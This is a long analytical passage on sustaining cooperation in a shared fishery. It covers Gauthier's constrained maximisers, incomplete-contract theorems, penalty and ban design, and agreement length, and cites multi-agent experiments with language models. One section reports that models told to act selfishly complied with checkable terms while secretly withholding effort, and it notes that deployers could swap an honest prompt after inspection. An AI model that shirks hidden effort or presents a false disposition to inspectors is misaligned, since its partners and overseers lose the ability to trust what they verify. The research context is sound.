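Parfit also denied that an act is rational merely because it follows from a useful disposition. He imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but ignoring this one would mean dying for a coconut, which makes no sense. Similarly,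 an agent might have good reason to become trustworthy and still have no self-interested reason to keep a promise that will kill it. Gauthier revised his position several times. By 2013 he described cooperators as agents that refuse to leave joint gains unclaimed, and no longer as maximisers of any kind. He presented this as a different idea of rationality, without adding any concern for others.

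Whether such acts are rational matters less for software, because a programmer can fix a disposition in advance and let other programs read it. Peter Danielson designed programs of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that programs that read one another's code can get stuck in an endless loop, for example if one copies its partner's move and the partner does the opposite of what it does. Danielson managed to write an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and defects against those that always defect. But another of his programs did as well against most of these opponents and better against unconditional cooperators, which it exploited.

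*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that complete transparency between decision procedures is logically inconsistent, and that evolution cannot produce reliable physical signs of trustworthiness. It proposes a form of partial transparency that avoids the inconsistency and still leads to conditional cooperation. Gauthier's argument therefore doesn't require perfect recognition, but it does require impostors to seem less honest than honest agents do.

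### What a contract cannot tell apart

A constrained maximiser keeps its agreements, but this helps little in situations the agreements don't cover. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that contracts will always have such gaps and that rules alone cannot close them.

Suppose the fish multiply by 2.5 in good seasons and by 1.5 in poor ones. From a full lake, the five agents can sustain a catch of 12 each in a good season but less than 7 each in a poor one. If the court can't tell the seasons apart, the contract has to set the same limit for both. A limit of 10 each wastes fish in good seasons and runs the lake down in poor ones. Huang and colleagues call a set of situations an incontractible cell when the contract must treat them alike but no single combination of actions is best in all of them.

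They measure the damage as a "cooperation gap". For any mechanism M, which may include fines, payments and restrictions, the gap is

Δ(M) = average of (W* − W_M)

where W* is the highest total payoff the group could reach in a given situation, and W_M is the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents have under M.

The proof assumes that, under any available mechanism, there are situations in which none of the best joint actions is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents must then settle for something worse. Let γ be the smallest loss from any joint action that is not the best, and p_min the probability of the least likely situation. In at least one situation, the agents lose γ or more. In the others the loss may be zero but never negative, so

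Δ(M) ≥ p_min × γ > 0

Since neither number depends on the mechanism, no improvement in the rules can push the loss below this floor.

The result depends largely on the assumption, so it is only as strong as the reasons for accepting that assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for certain dilemmas if an agent can cheat without changing the evidence. The agent then faces the same fine whether or not it cheats, so the fine cannot influence its choice. The assumption also holds if the agent gains more by cheating than the mechanism can take away. They accept that the result fails if a contract can cover everything, or if it can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

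The lake example illustrates the size of the loss when catches can be hidden. Suppose a contract fines any agent that lands more than 10 fish in the first round of the two-round game, and can use no other evidence. In one game out of ten, fog lets the agents land fish unseen. They then all take 20, and the group ends up with 100 fish instead of 150. The group therefore loses an average of 5 fish per game. The formula guarantees only that the average loss is at least 1 fish, because it uses the smallest possible damage, the 10 fish that the group loses when a single agent overfishes.

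Economists disagree about how much these gaps matter. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can forecast their payoffs may not need to describe the events behind them, because they could write the contract in terms of payoffs instead. Their argument assumes that the parties can commit never to renegotiate, and critics doubted that this assumption is justified when situations are complex and people's reasoning is limited.

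### What prosocial agents change

Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is the total for the whole group, including itself, and λ is the weight it gives that total. In the two-round lake game, an agent that overfishes gains 6 fish, while the group as a whole loses 10. The agent therefore holds back if λ is at least 0.6, which amounts to valuing another agent's fish at three-eighths of its own. Fog makes no difference, because it wasn't holding back out of fear of a fine.

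Under mild conditions, a high enough λ makes the best joint action an equilibrium in every situation. But the agents must know enough about the situation to work out what that action is. Prosocial agents that mistake a poor season for a good one will still overfish. Prosociality has an advantage over a contract when the agents can see something that the court can't.

### Experiments with hidden effort

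Huang and colleagues tested five language models on scenarios from GT-HarmBench, a collection of AI safety problems written as simple games. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is better if the other player also cooperates but risky otherwise. They added to each game a choice between high and low effort, which could not be observed when enforcing a contract. In one scenario, two companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that claims to enforce them is making a real effort.

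The researchers told some players to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's payoff, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows how often the players reached the best joint outcome, which includes high effort from both.

| Game and type of agreement | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
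| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced by code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced by code | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish players usually took the actions that could be checked but put in less effort. They chose the cooperative action in 82% of Prisoner's Dilemma games and 98% of stag hunts, but reached the best outcome in well under half. In versions without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial players under enforced contracts was 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

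The near-perfect scores in the last column were easy to achieve, because the prompts listed the payoffs and a model told to maximise the total had only to choose the option with the largest total. The results for players without that instruction are more informative. Huang and colleagues estimated λ for these players from games without contracts or hidden effort, and four of the five models came out at or near zero. GPT-5.4 scored 0.11, well below the 0.6 that the lake example requires. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, clearly gave weight to others, with a λ of at least 4.1.

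Yet an agreement that nobody would enforce raised these players' success in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 9.2% to 88.7%. They even put in the hidden effort, which the agreement wasn't allowed to mention. Most of the models thus seem to take promises seriously while caring little about the other player, which makes them closer to Gauthier's agent than to a prosocial one. They may partly be following instructions, since a published example of the prompt tells players to honour their commitment.

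### Experiments at the lake

The researchers also added contracts to the GovSim fishery, where a group of five could sustainably catch 600 fish over 12 months. In a second version, the fish population grew each month by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random, instead of doubling.

Across all types of agreement, fully prosocial groups caught about 120 more fish than fully selfish ones and kept the lake alive 4.2 months longer. When growth was random, they still caught 109 more. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 fish, whether growth was steady or random. Agreements enforced by code reduced the catch by 28 fish when growth was steady and made no clear difference when it was random.

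This comparison makes contracts look worse than the theorem does. With steady growth, the agents could have written an ideal contract, but they set limits far below what the lake could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was provably wasteful. Some of the prosocial agents' advantage in this setting therefore comes from poor drafting, which better negotiators could correct. Enforcement also did not change the agents' aims. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds under coded contracts, compared with 38.7% under unenforced ones.

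Prosocial groups were also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues report that a single selfish agent could make the fishery collapse, and that a selfish agent gained most relative to the others when no other agent was selfish.

### Whether good dispositions survive competition

Within any group in the two-round lake game, an overfisher ends up with 10 more fish than each restrained neighbour, so restraint will disappear if agents imitate the most successful member of their own group. But a group where everyone shows restraint does better than one where everyone overfishes, so restraint could spread where whole groups compete, for instance if customers choose between teams of agents.

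Tewolde and colleagues doubt that good dispositions are a safe basis for cooperation, because prompts and training that make a model more cooperative depend on the goodwill of whoever builds or deploys it. They cite findings that models trained to reason are more likely to free-ride, and that programs that learn independently of each other in one-shot dilemmas tend to end up defecting. In their own one-shot games with no aid to cooperation, recent models consistently defected, with or without extended reasoning.

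Those models were told to maximise their own points, so the result shows only that the instruction overrode any cooperative disposition they had, not how they would behave by default. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, with an unenforced agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling players to maximise their own payoff cut their success from 88.7% to 10.4%. A deployer who wants a selfish agent may only need to add a sentence to its prompt.

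Deployers would have a reason to leave that sentence out if other agents could detect it and refuse to deal. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code before working together. This would make software translucent in Gauthier's sense. But Parfit's point about timing still applies, because a deployer could show an honest prompt during the inspection and replace it afterwards. Training the disposition into the model would make the swap harder, though a partner could no longer check for the disposition by reading the prompt.

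An experiment could test this by letting deployers choose their agents' dispositions and keep what the agents earn. The agents would inspect one another imperfectly, some deployers would try to pass off selfish agents as honest, and the least profitable agents would drop out over many generations. If honest agents kept their share of the population without outside enforcement, that would be strong evidence for Gauthier's view. If impostors learned to pass inspection and took over, the sceptics would be right that dispositions need a mechanism to protect them.

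The claim that contracts are not enough needs a different test, in which selfish agents fish under the best contract an expert can write. If they caught as much as prosocial agents, the 120-fish gap would have come from how the contracts were written. If they caught less, and only where they knew something that the contract could not use, the loss would be the kind that Huang and colleagues' theorem describes.

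## How large a breach penalty should be and what form it should take

Some agents will keep a promise to take 10 fish because they care about their neighbours or about keeping their word. For the others, the agreement has to specify a penalty for breaking it. A heavy enough penalty can stop anyone from breaching. A lighter one can make the breaching agent compensate for the damage, while still letting it breach if that is worthwhile to it.

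### Enough to deter

Economists usually start from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from the best other use of his time. If the offence brings him Y, and he has a probability p of conviction and a fine of f, his expected utility is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

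where U measures how much he values each outcome. For an agent that cares only about its average number of fish, which economists call risk-neutral, this comes to Y − pf. The penalty deters such an agent if

p × f ≥ Y

or, in words, if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the gain.

An agent at the lake that takes 30 fish instead of 10 gains 20. If the others always find out, a fine of 20 removes the profit. If they detect only half of all breaches, the fine must be at least 40, and if they detect one in ten, 200. (These figures leave out the cheat's own share of the later damage, which makes cheating slightly less attractive.)

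In the formula, a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. Becker pointed out that catching offenders requires spending on police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, a government that halves the chance of conviction and doubles the fine deters just as many people for less money. The cheapest policy would then be to watch almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on the few who are caught. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so severely while catching so few.

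The argument weakens if offenders like taking risks, because a higher chance of conviction then deters them more than a proportionally higher fine. Becker cited estimates for seven major crimes in the United States that mostly showed this pattern. An offender's wealth also limits how large a fine can be. At the lake, a cheat with 30 fish and no savings needs 7 of them to live, so any fine above 23 fish, including one of 200, would kill it. If the group is unwilling to starve anyone, its largest usable fine deters the breach only when the chance of detection is at least 20/23, or about 87%.

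### Enough to repair the harm

Contract law mostly aims at compensation. Under expectation damages, the party that breaks a contract pays the victim enough to leave it as well off as if the contract had been kept. The parties can also agree on a sum in advance, called liquidated damages, so they don't have to prove the loss later. Common-law courts have traditionally refused to enforce such a sum if it far exceeds any loss the parties could have foreseen.

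In the two-round version of the lake, a lone catch of 30 cuts everyone's share of the second round from 20 fish to 12, so the four victims lose 32 between them. The two aims lead to different penalties:

| Aim of the penalty | If the others always detect a breach | If they detect half of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the immediate gain of 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Make the cheat expect to pay for the harm of 32 | 32 | 64 |

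Here the penalty for harm is the larger of the two, so it also deters. Becker noted that this happens whenever the harm to victims exceeds the gain to offenders, since charging for the harm then eliminates the offence. The two aims call for different penalties when a fish is worth much more to the agent that takes it. Suppose a passing trader offers one agent goods worth 3 fish for every extra fish it can deliver today. Its 20 extra fish are then worth 60. After losing 8 fish in the next round and paying 32 in compensation, the agent is still 20 ahead. A fine of 60 would have prevented this deal, even though the compensation leaves its neighbours no worse off than before.

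Becker derived the compensation rule for an ideal case in which catching offenders costs nothing. He argued that when it does cost something, the offender should pay that cost too. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats "punishment equal to damage" and "enough punishment to deter" as special cases of a more general rule. Under this rule, the punishment should equal the net cost of adjusting punishments so that one more crime occurs. That cost includes both the damage and any resulting increase or decrease in enforcement costs, so the right penalty may be higher or lower than the damage.

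The harm of a breach at the lake also depends on what the other agents do in the same round. If one agent takes 30 fish, its neighbours lose 32. If two agents take 30 each, only 10 fish remain, the next round opens with 20, and all five agents starve on 4 each. A penalty of 32 agreed in advance would therefore cover one breach but be far too low if two agents breached at once. Agents that want to allow breach in return for a penalty need some way to keep a second agent from breaching in the same round.

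### A price for leaving

The parties can agree on the penalty for leaving when they make the contract, instead of assessing damages after a breach. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed contracts that either party may leave at any time by paying the other a stated sum. The larger the sum, the more strongly the contract binds them. The parties don't have to list the events that would justify leaving, or prove that one of them has happened. This helps with events that only one party can see, since that party might otherwise lie about them.

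Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, give an example in which such a contract makes a deal possible. A buyer needs a task done, and a seller can do it, but either may receive a better offer elsewhere before the work begins. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer can expect to pay 50 and the seller can expect to earn 55, so no price suits both if the contract is fully binding. Instead, they agree on a price of 52.5 and let the buyer leave for a penalty of 30 and the seller for a penalty of 20. Counting these penalties, the buyer now spends 45.8 on average and the seller earns 61.7. Both do better than without a contract because each can still take an exceptionally good outside offer.

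The seller would profit from leaving for any offer above 72.5, but in equilibrium it stays until the offer exceeds 87, because the buyer may leave instead and pay it 30. This waiting preserves some contracts that the parties would do better to end. Sandholm and Lesser proved that levelled commitment can still do better than a fully binding contract. It also need not do worse if outside offers have known limits, since the parties can set the exit payments so high that nobody leaves.

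A price for leaving has to cover more at the lake, because an agent's neighbours still depend on the same water after it leaves a fishing agreement, whereas the seller is free to work for somebody else when the buyer leaves. In the two-round game, the price would have to be at least 32 fish to cover the neighbours' loss. The agreement also needs a penalty for breach, because an agent can skip the payment and overfish in secret. If the others detect half of all secret breaches, the penalty for each one detected must be more than twice the price for leaving, or over 64 fish. Otherwise, an agent could expect to give up fewer fish by cheating than by leaving openly.

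Sandholm and Lesser also suggest exit payments that rise over time. Agents can then sign early at little risk, while the growing payment discourages them from repeatedly leaving and rejoining.

### Compensation and the cost of proposing

In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) asked when proposing agreements would spread through a population, given that it takes effort. Their agents meet in random pairs to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they tend to copy whoever earns more. A proposer pays a set-up cost ε and asks its partner to promise cooperation. If the partner refuses, they don't play, and neither earns anything from the game. If the partner accepts and then cheats, it pays the proposer compensation of δ. The population also contains agents that always cooperate but never propose, agents that cheat and refuse to promise, and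 agents that promise and then cheat.

Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, T the payoff from cheating a cooperator and S the payoff of the victim, with mutual cheating worth 0. In a large population, proposers have the advantage over agents that refuse to promise if

ε < 2R/5

and over agents that promise and then cheat if δ is greater than both

(T − R − S)/2 + 3ε/4 and (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5ε/6.

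These formulas apply to the pairs of agents used earlier to illustrate Gauthier's argument. Relative to the 20 fish they get when both overfish, R is 10, T is 16 and S is −6. The proposer must give up less than 4 fish to make the proposal. If it gives up 1, the compensation must exceed 6.8 fish, only slightly more than the 6 that an agent gains by cheating.

In the main example, T was 2, R was 1 and S was −1. With a set-up cost of 0.05, the formulas require compensation of at least 1.04, and the researchers set it at 4. The population then consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time and entirely of agents that cheat and refuse to promise 19% of the time. Proposers don't remain dominant permanently, because agents that cooperate without proposing save the set-up cost and can slowly replace them. A population of these agents has no protection from cheats.

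Han and colleagues attribute the success of proposers to the compensation, which goes to the victim. Because the victim may even profit from it, the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise. But the model assumes that the cheat pays the compensation, and it lets a proposer refuse to interact with anyone who won't promise. Five agents who share a lake can't avoid a sixth that refuses to sign and goes on fishing. The condition on δ therefore applies to the lake better than the condition on ε.

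The timing of the set-up cost also matters. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues added agents that accept and keep agreements but never pay to propose one. If proposers paid only after learning that a partner would accept, they could hold off cheats by themselves. If they had to pay beforehand, they succeeded only alongside these free-riders, and cheats took over when the researchers removed the free-riders. It is therefore better to find out who is interested before spending anything on an agreement, because a lone proposer that pays beforehand loses its set-up cost every time it meets an agent that always refuses.

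The researchers also studied longer relationships in which agents sometimes cheat by mistake. An agent that cheated could apologise by making a payment, and its partner would then automatically forgive it. When the payment was less than what an agent gave up by cooperating (6 fish in the lake example), agents that accepted agreements, cheated every time and apologised every time took over the population. An apology payment therefore has to satisfy the deterrence condition, like any other penalty.

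### Bans and survival

A fine works only if the cheat has something to hand over. A ban from the lake takes away future catches instead. At a discount factor of d, a ban of k rounds that starts in the next round costs an agent

10 × (d + d² + … + dᵏ)

fish in present value. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the same gain of 20. The last column assumes that agents can store fish, unlike in the original example, where missing a single round is fatal.

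| Length of the ban | Cost to the cheat | Lowest chance of detection that deters | Stored fish needed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9.0 | none is enough | 7 |
| 2 rounds | 17.1 | none is enough | 14 |
| 3 rounds | 24.4 | 82% | 21 |
| 6 rounds | 42.2 | 47% | 42 |
| Permanent | 90.0 | 22% | no store lasts |

A three-round ban is enough to deter cheating when the others notice every breach, but they need a six-round ban if they notice only half. Below a 22% chance of detection, even a permanent ban isn't enough, because it can't take away more than the cheat's future use of the lake.

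An agent that keeps to the limit eats 7 of its 10 fish each round and stores 3, so it needs seven rounds to save the 21 fish it would eat during a three-round ban. A cheat that catches 30 fish and eats 7 has 23 left, which is enough to last the ban. The ban is more dangerous to a falsely accused agent than to a cheat, because the falsely accused agent has no stolen fish to live on. The group could confiscate the cheat's extra 20 fish before banning it, but the cheat would then have 3 left and would starve in the first round of the ban unless it had savings.

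Milder penalties can deter the same breach without killing anyone. The group could cut the cheat's limit from 10 fish to 7, which is just enough to live on. The cheat loses only 3 fish a round, but after 13 rounds the loss is worth 20.1 fish. The group could also split the ban into four single rounds, with three rounds of normal fishing between each ban and the next. That loss is worth 21.3 fish, and the cheat never needs more than 7 in store. Both penalties take a long time to serve, so they work only if the agreement lasts and the cheat can't leave for another lake.

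### Fixed, health-adjusted and graduated bans in one simulation

Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, simulated a group that can punish members only by excluding them and suffers when it excludes too many. Ninety agents try to climb out of a 60-level pit. They must defeat an enemy on each level, and the enemies are stronger higher up. An agent can attack, defend or cower. Cowering lets it recover a little health and stamina while others take the risk. Defeated enemies leave swords, shields and potions, but never enough for everyone.

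The agents vote on contracts that oblige anyone in good enough condition to attack or defend. A breach therefore means refusing to fight, rather than taking too much. An elected chair can bar an agent that breaks the contract from the loot for a number of levels. The researchers compared three ways to set that number:

- Under fixed bans, every offender was excluded for the same number of levels.
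- Under health-adjusted bans, the chair added a level for an offender whose health was at least one standard deviation above the group's average and took one off for an offender at least that far below it.
- Under graduated bans, each repeated breach added one level, up to a maximum.

They tried lengths from 0 to 10 levels and ran the simulation 30 times for each. They also varied whether a ban continued or lapsed when a new chair took office. They measured success by the average level the group reached.

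Fixed bans worked best when they lasted four levels, if they stayed in force after the chair changed. With no bans, agents that cowered kept taking weapons they hardly used. Bans of seven levels or more did about as badly as no bans, because they left too many agents without the equipment to fight. If bans ended with each change of chair, the best length was two levels, and long bans did less damage because offenders seldom served them in full.

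Health-adjusted bans gave better results than fixed ones when the starting length was short, though long starting lengths were still harmful. Blackledge and colleagues attribute the improvement to leniency towards weak agents, who could equip themselves and become useful again. But the scheme also lengthens bans for healthy agents, and the largest improvement came at a starting length of zero, where there was no ban to shorten. The researchers attribute that improvement to bans rising from zero to one. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of shortening and lengthening bans, which would take one version that only shortens them and another that only lengthens them. Becker gives an independent argument for some leniency. If punishing also harms the group, it should punish less those whom punishment hardly influences, and an agent that would die by complying is an extreme case.

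With graduated bans, the group climbed higher as the maximum rose to five levels, and then did equally well with any maximum up to ten, because agents never reached the longest bans. Before receiving a five-level ban, an agent must already have served bans of one, two, three and four levels, or ten levels in all. Between bans it could collect weapons and start fighting again. This result therefore shows that a high maximum does no harm when no agent reaches it, but not that a ten-level ban is harmless.

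Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated bans are the best of the three, but they also report that all three did equally well at the best length, four levels. The advantage of graduated bans is that a badly chosen maximum does less harm. This is valuable to real groups, which can't rerun their history to find the best maximum. Health-adjusted bans gave similar protection against starting too low. The researchers report only averages, without the spread between runs or a significance test, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

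Long bans failed in the game because the group needed the excluded agents to fight. In a fishery, an excluded agent leaves more fish for the others, so a long ban does them little harm unless they need its help, for instance to watch for cheats. According to the researchers, short bans helped mainly by directing weapons to the agents that used them. That could have produced the same result even if the threat of exclusion had deterred nobody.

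### What graduated penalties would do at the lake

Graduated bans of one, two and three rounds would not stop a calculating agent from overfishing. The first time it catches 30 fish, it gains 20 extra fish and loses 9 to the ban, a net gain of 11. The second breach still gains it 2.9, and only the third leaves it worse off. But one such breach is enough to put all five agents in danger of starving. Penalties that start small are safe only where the group can survive the first few breaches.

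Ostrom's principle allows for this, because sanctions under it grow with the seriousness of a breach as well as with repetition. If detection is certain, a one-round ban is enough to deter an agent from taking up to 9 fish too many, and a two-round ban up to 17. A catch of 30 requires a three-round ban, even for a first breach. An agent that miscounts and lands 12 fish then gets a short ban or just a warning, while a deliberate raid gets a penalty large enough to deter it the first time. Matching the penalty to the size of the breach also gives an agent that has decided to cheat a reason to take less, which it wouldn't have if every breach led to permanent exclusion.

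### Penalties that begin only when the resource is scarce

A fishing group might prefer to punish cheating only when stocks run low. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) models this choice. Agents in a large population either cooperate or cheat, and they gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff. The resource recovers when enough of them cooperate and declines when too few do. The paper compares a fine that applies in full when the resource is abundant and fades as it runs out with one that applies in full when the resource is exhausted and fades as it recovers.

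With the scarcity fine, full cooperation with a full resource is never stable, however large the fine. Once the resource has recovered, cheaters are no longer fined, so cheating spreads again. A weak fine may leave the population with some cooperation but no resource. A strong fine prevents total collapse from being a stable outcome, but the population may settle at an intermediate level or swing between an abundant resource and a depleted one.

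The abundance fine can make full cooperation stable if it exceeds what an agent gains by cheating a cooperator when the resource is plentiful. However, total collapse is also stable, because the fine disappears along with the resource. In one example, full cooperation needed a very favourable start. A population that began with 90% cooperators and the resource at 70% of its maximum reached it, while one that began with 35% cooperators and the resource at 30% collapsed.

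Cao and colleagues conclude that it is better to punish early than late. Their results support this for a group that already cooperates and has a healthy stock. For example, if a lake agreement imposed fines only below 60 fish, the first cheat could take 30 from a full lake without being fined. For a group close to ruin, however, a fine that applies only when the stock is abundant comes too late to help. The comparison also omits punishing at all times. In their model, a constant fine that exceeds the gain from cheating in every state would always make cooperation the better choice. Deciding when to punish is therefore difficult mainly for groups that lack the resources to punish all the time.

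Agents that meet repeatedly and respond to each other's last move may need weaker incentives to cooperate. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a punishment equal to the cost of cooperating, applied while the resource was full, always led to a full resource in the numerical results, whatever strategy the population started with. When the resource was depleted, a large enough reward for cooperating prevented total collapse, whatever the punishment. A group with an exhausted fishery might therefore do better to pay its members to fish less, if it can still afford to. Mandal and colleagues also recommend moderate sanctions, arguing that severe ones may drive partners away. Agents can't leave in their model, so it doesn't test this advice.

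## How long an agreement should bind

If an agent cheats by catching 30 fish and is punished by having its limit cut from 10 fish to 7, the punishment takes 13 rounds to cancel out the gain, so it is too weak in an agreement that lasts only five rounds. A longer agreement gives mild penalties time to work, but it also holds everyone to a limit that may turn out to be wrong.

### What each extra round is worth

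Suppose an outside enforcer holds all five agents to 10 fish each for T rounds, and in the round after that they grab whatever they can. The lake is full when the limit lapses, so each agent gets a fifth of 100 fish. Its total is

10T + 20

compared with 20 if everyone grabs at once. Each extra round under the limit is worth 10 fish. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the whole agreement today is 100 − 80 × 0.9ᵀ.

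| Rounds under the limit | Total catch per agent | Value today at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 120 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 220 | 90.3 |

A twenty-first round would add less than 1 fish in present value for this agent. An agent with a discount factor below one half would prefer not to sign.

However long the fishing limit lasts, it only postpones the collapse unless the agents renew it. Once it lapses, one round of unrestricted fishing is enough to empty the lake, and all five agents starve in the next round. When the limit lapses, the lake is as full as it was when they signed, so they have the same reasons to sign again, but they must do so before anyone goes fishing.

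Governments had to avoid a similar gap under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Its first emission limits covered the five years from 2008 to 2012. The economist Bård Harstad recounts in *On International Cooperation* (2024) that countries then disagreed over whether the next limits should last five years or eight. They chose eight, so that these limits would end when their pledges under the Paris Agreement were due to take effect.

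### Correcting the limit or renewing it

The main argument for a short term is that it lets the agents correct a bad limit. Suppose the water warms, and the fish left in the lake multiply by 1.8 each round instead of doubling. The lake can still sustain a catch of almost 9 fish per round for each of the five agents, but their limit is 10. If they keep fishing up to the limit, the next four rounds start with 100, 90, 72 and about 40 fish, and the fourth catch empties the lake.

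If the agreement lasts one round, the agents can cut back to 7 fish each when they find 90 fish instead of 100, and the lake recovers to 99. If it lasts two rounds, they can't cut back until only 72 fish are left, and then even minimum rations take more than the lake can replace.

Short terms carry a different risk, because every renewal can fail. For example, one agent may hold out for a larger share. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, a group that signs for five rounds at a time has an 86% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a lapse, compared with 38% for a group that signs for one round at a time. Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström studied this trade-off for contracts in general in 1987. As Harstad summarises their result, the best contract is shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when rewriting the contract costs more.

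A better rule can avoid part of the trade-off. If the agents promised always to leave 55 fish in the water, each would catch 9 fish a round in normal times instead of 10, and still almost 9 after the water warmed, without renegotiating. Harstad makes the same point about climate treaties. If countries could verify every relevant change and make their limits depend on it, uncertainty would give them no reason to set an end date.

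### A known last round

Without an enforcer, a known end can destroy the agreement from the start. Suppose the five promise to take 10 fish each for five rounds, everyone knows that nobody will hold back in round 6, and the only way to respond to a breach is to stop holding back too. Round 5 is then the same as the first round of the two-round game. Leaving survival aside, each of the five gets more fish by taking 20, whatever the others do. All five take 20, and the lake is empty by the end of round 5.

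But now round 5 is the real last round, so the same reasoning applies to round 4, then to round 3, and so on back to round 1. The agents all take 20 fish in round 1 and finish with 20 each, instead of the 70 each they would have had with an enforcer. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

The argument depends on when the agents stop dealing with each other, which may be long after the agreement's end date. If they expect to renew after round 5, an agent that cheats in round 5 can lose the renewal, so it still has a reason to keep its word.

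The argument also fails if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose the agents fish together again after each round with probability p, and value present and future fish equally. An agent that keeps its promise can expect 10/(1 − p) fish. One that takes 20, after which everyone fishes the lake empty, can expect 20 + 16p. Keeping the promise is better if p is above about 0.68, which is close to the threshold of 2/3 for deterring a catch of 30 by permanent exclusion. At p = 0.68 the agents meet only about three times on average, but a promise can hold because they don't know when they will stop, whereas it can unravel if they know they will meet exactly a hundred times.

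People often cooperate even when they know the end is coming, as the players in Ostrom's common-pool resource experiments did. Laboratory experiments comparing known and random endings have had mixed results.

### Experiments on long commitments

Schneider and Weber, in *Long-term commitment and cooperation*, tested how the length of a commitment affects cooperation. Their players chose how long to stay with a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma that had a known last round and no enforcement. Longer relationships led to more cooperation, which backward induction doesn't predict. Many players avoided long commitments, and uncooperative players were less likely to make them than players who cooperated when their partner did.

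Schneider and Weber also found more cooperation when players had chosen a long commitment than when the experimenters imposed one. In one condition, players who had chosen a long commitment cooperated 98% of the time. Some of this effect probably arises because willingness to commit for a long time helps cooperative players find each other, which Gauthier's constrained maximisers also need to do. Finding cooperative partners this way is less useful to five agents who share a lake, because they can't exclude an unwilling neighbour.

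Promises may keep their force for at least three weeks. In *The Persistent Power of Promises*, Ederer and Schneider (2018) report an experiment with 707 students in Zurich and at Yale. One player decided whether to trust a second, who could either keep $42 and leave the first with nothing, or keep $30 and give the first a five in six chance of $36. Without messages, the second players chose the generous option 35% to 38% of the time. When they could send a message beforehand, such as a promise, they chose it 55% to 58% of the time. Whether they decided immediately, within a day or three weeks later made no significant difference.

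This suggests that a promise can remain effective for at least three weeks. But each player had to resist temptation only once, while an agent at the lake must resist it every round.

### Investment before a renegotiation

The length of an agreement can also affect what the agents invest in. Suppose one agent can plant a garden that takes 10 fish to plant and yields food worth 3 fish a round. While its fishing limit stays at 10, it recovers the 10 fish in four rounds. But at the next renegotiation, the others may argue that an agent with a garden needs fewer fish. If they agree that everyone should have the same amount of food, each gets 10.6, and the gardener's fishing limit falls to 7.6. The garden then leaves it only 0.6 better off each round than it was without one. If it plants the garden one round before the talks, it needs another twelve rounds after them to recover the 10 fish.

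Economists call this the hold-up problem. It is central to the model of climate treaties in *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012). Countries in the model can agree on limits to their emissions but not on how much each invests in green technology, which is harder to verify. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010) explains how an approaching renegotiation discourages that investment.

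In each period, a country builds windmills and then burns fossil fuel up to its emission limit. Let K be the cost of a windmill, q the share of it that survives to the next period, and d the discount factor. While the treaty still has periods to run, a country that builds one more windmill now can build q fewer in the next period. The net cost of the windmill is therefore

K(1 − dq)

In the last period before new negotiations, the country knows that the others will ask it to cut its emissions further if it has more windmills. In effect, it has to share the benefit of the surviving windmills with all n countries, so the net cost rises to

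K(1 − dq/n)

With five countries, a price of 100 and dq equal to 0.8, the net cost rises from 20 to 84. Countries invest the right amount in every period except the last, when they invest too little.

Harstad's first remedy is to make a treaty's limits stricter towards its end, because a country allowed to burn less fuel has more use for windmills. For the same reason, a short treaty should be stricter than a long one. But these limits are too strict once the windmills have been built.

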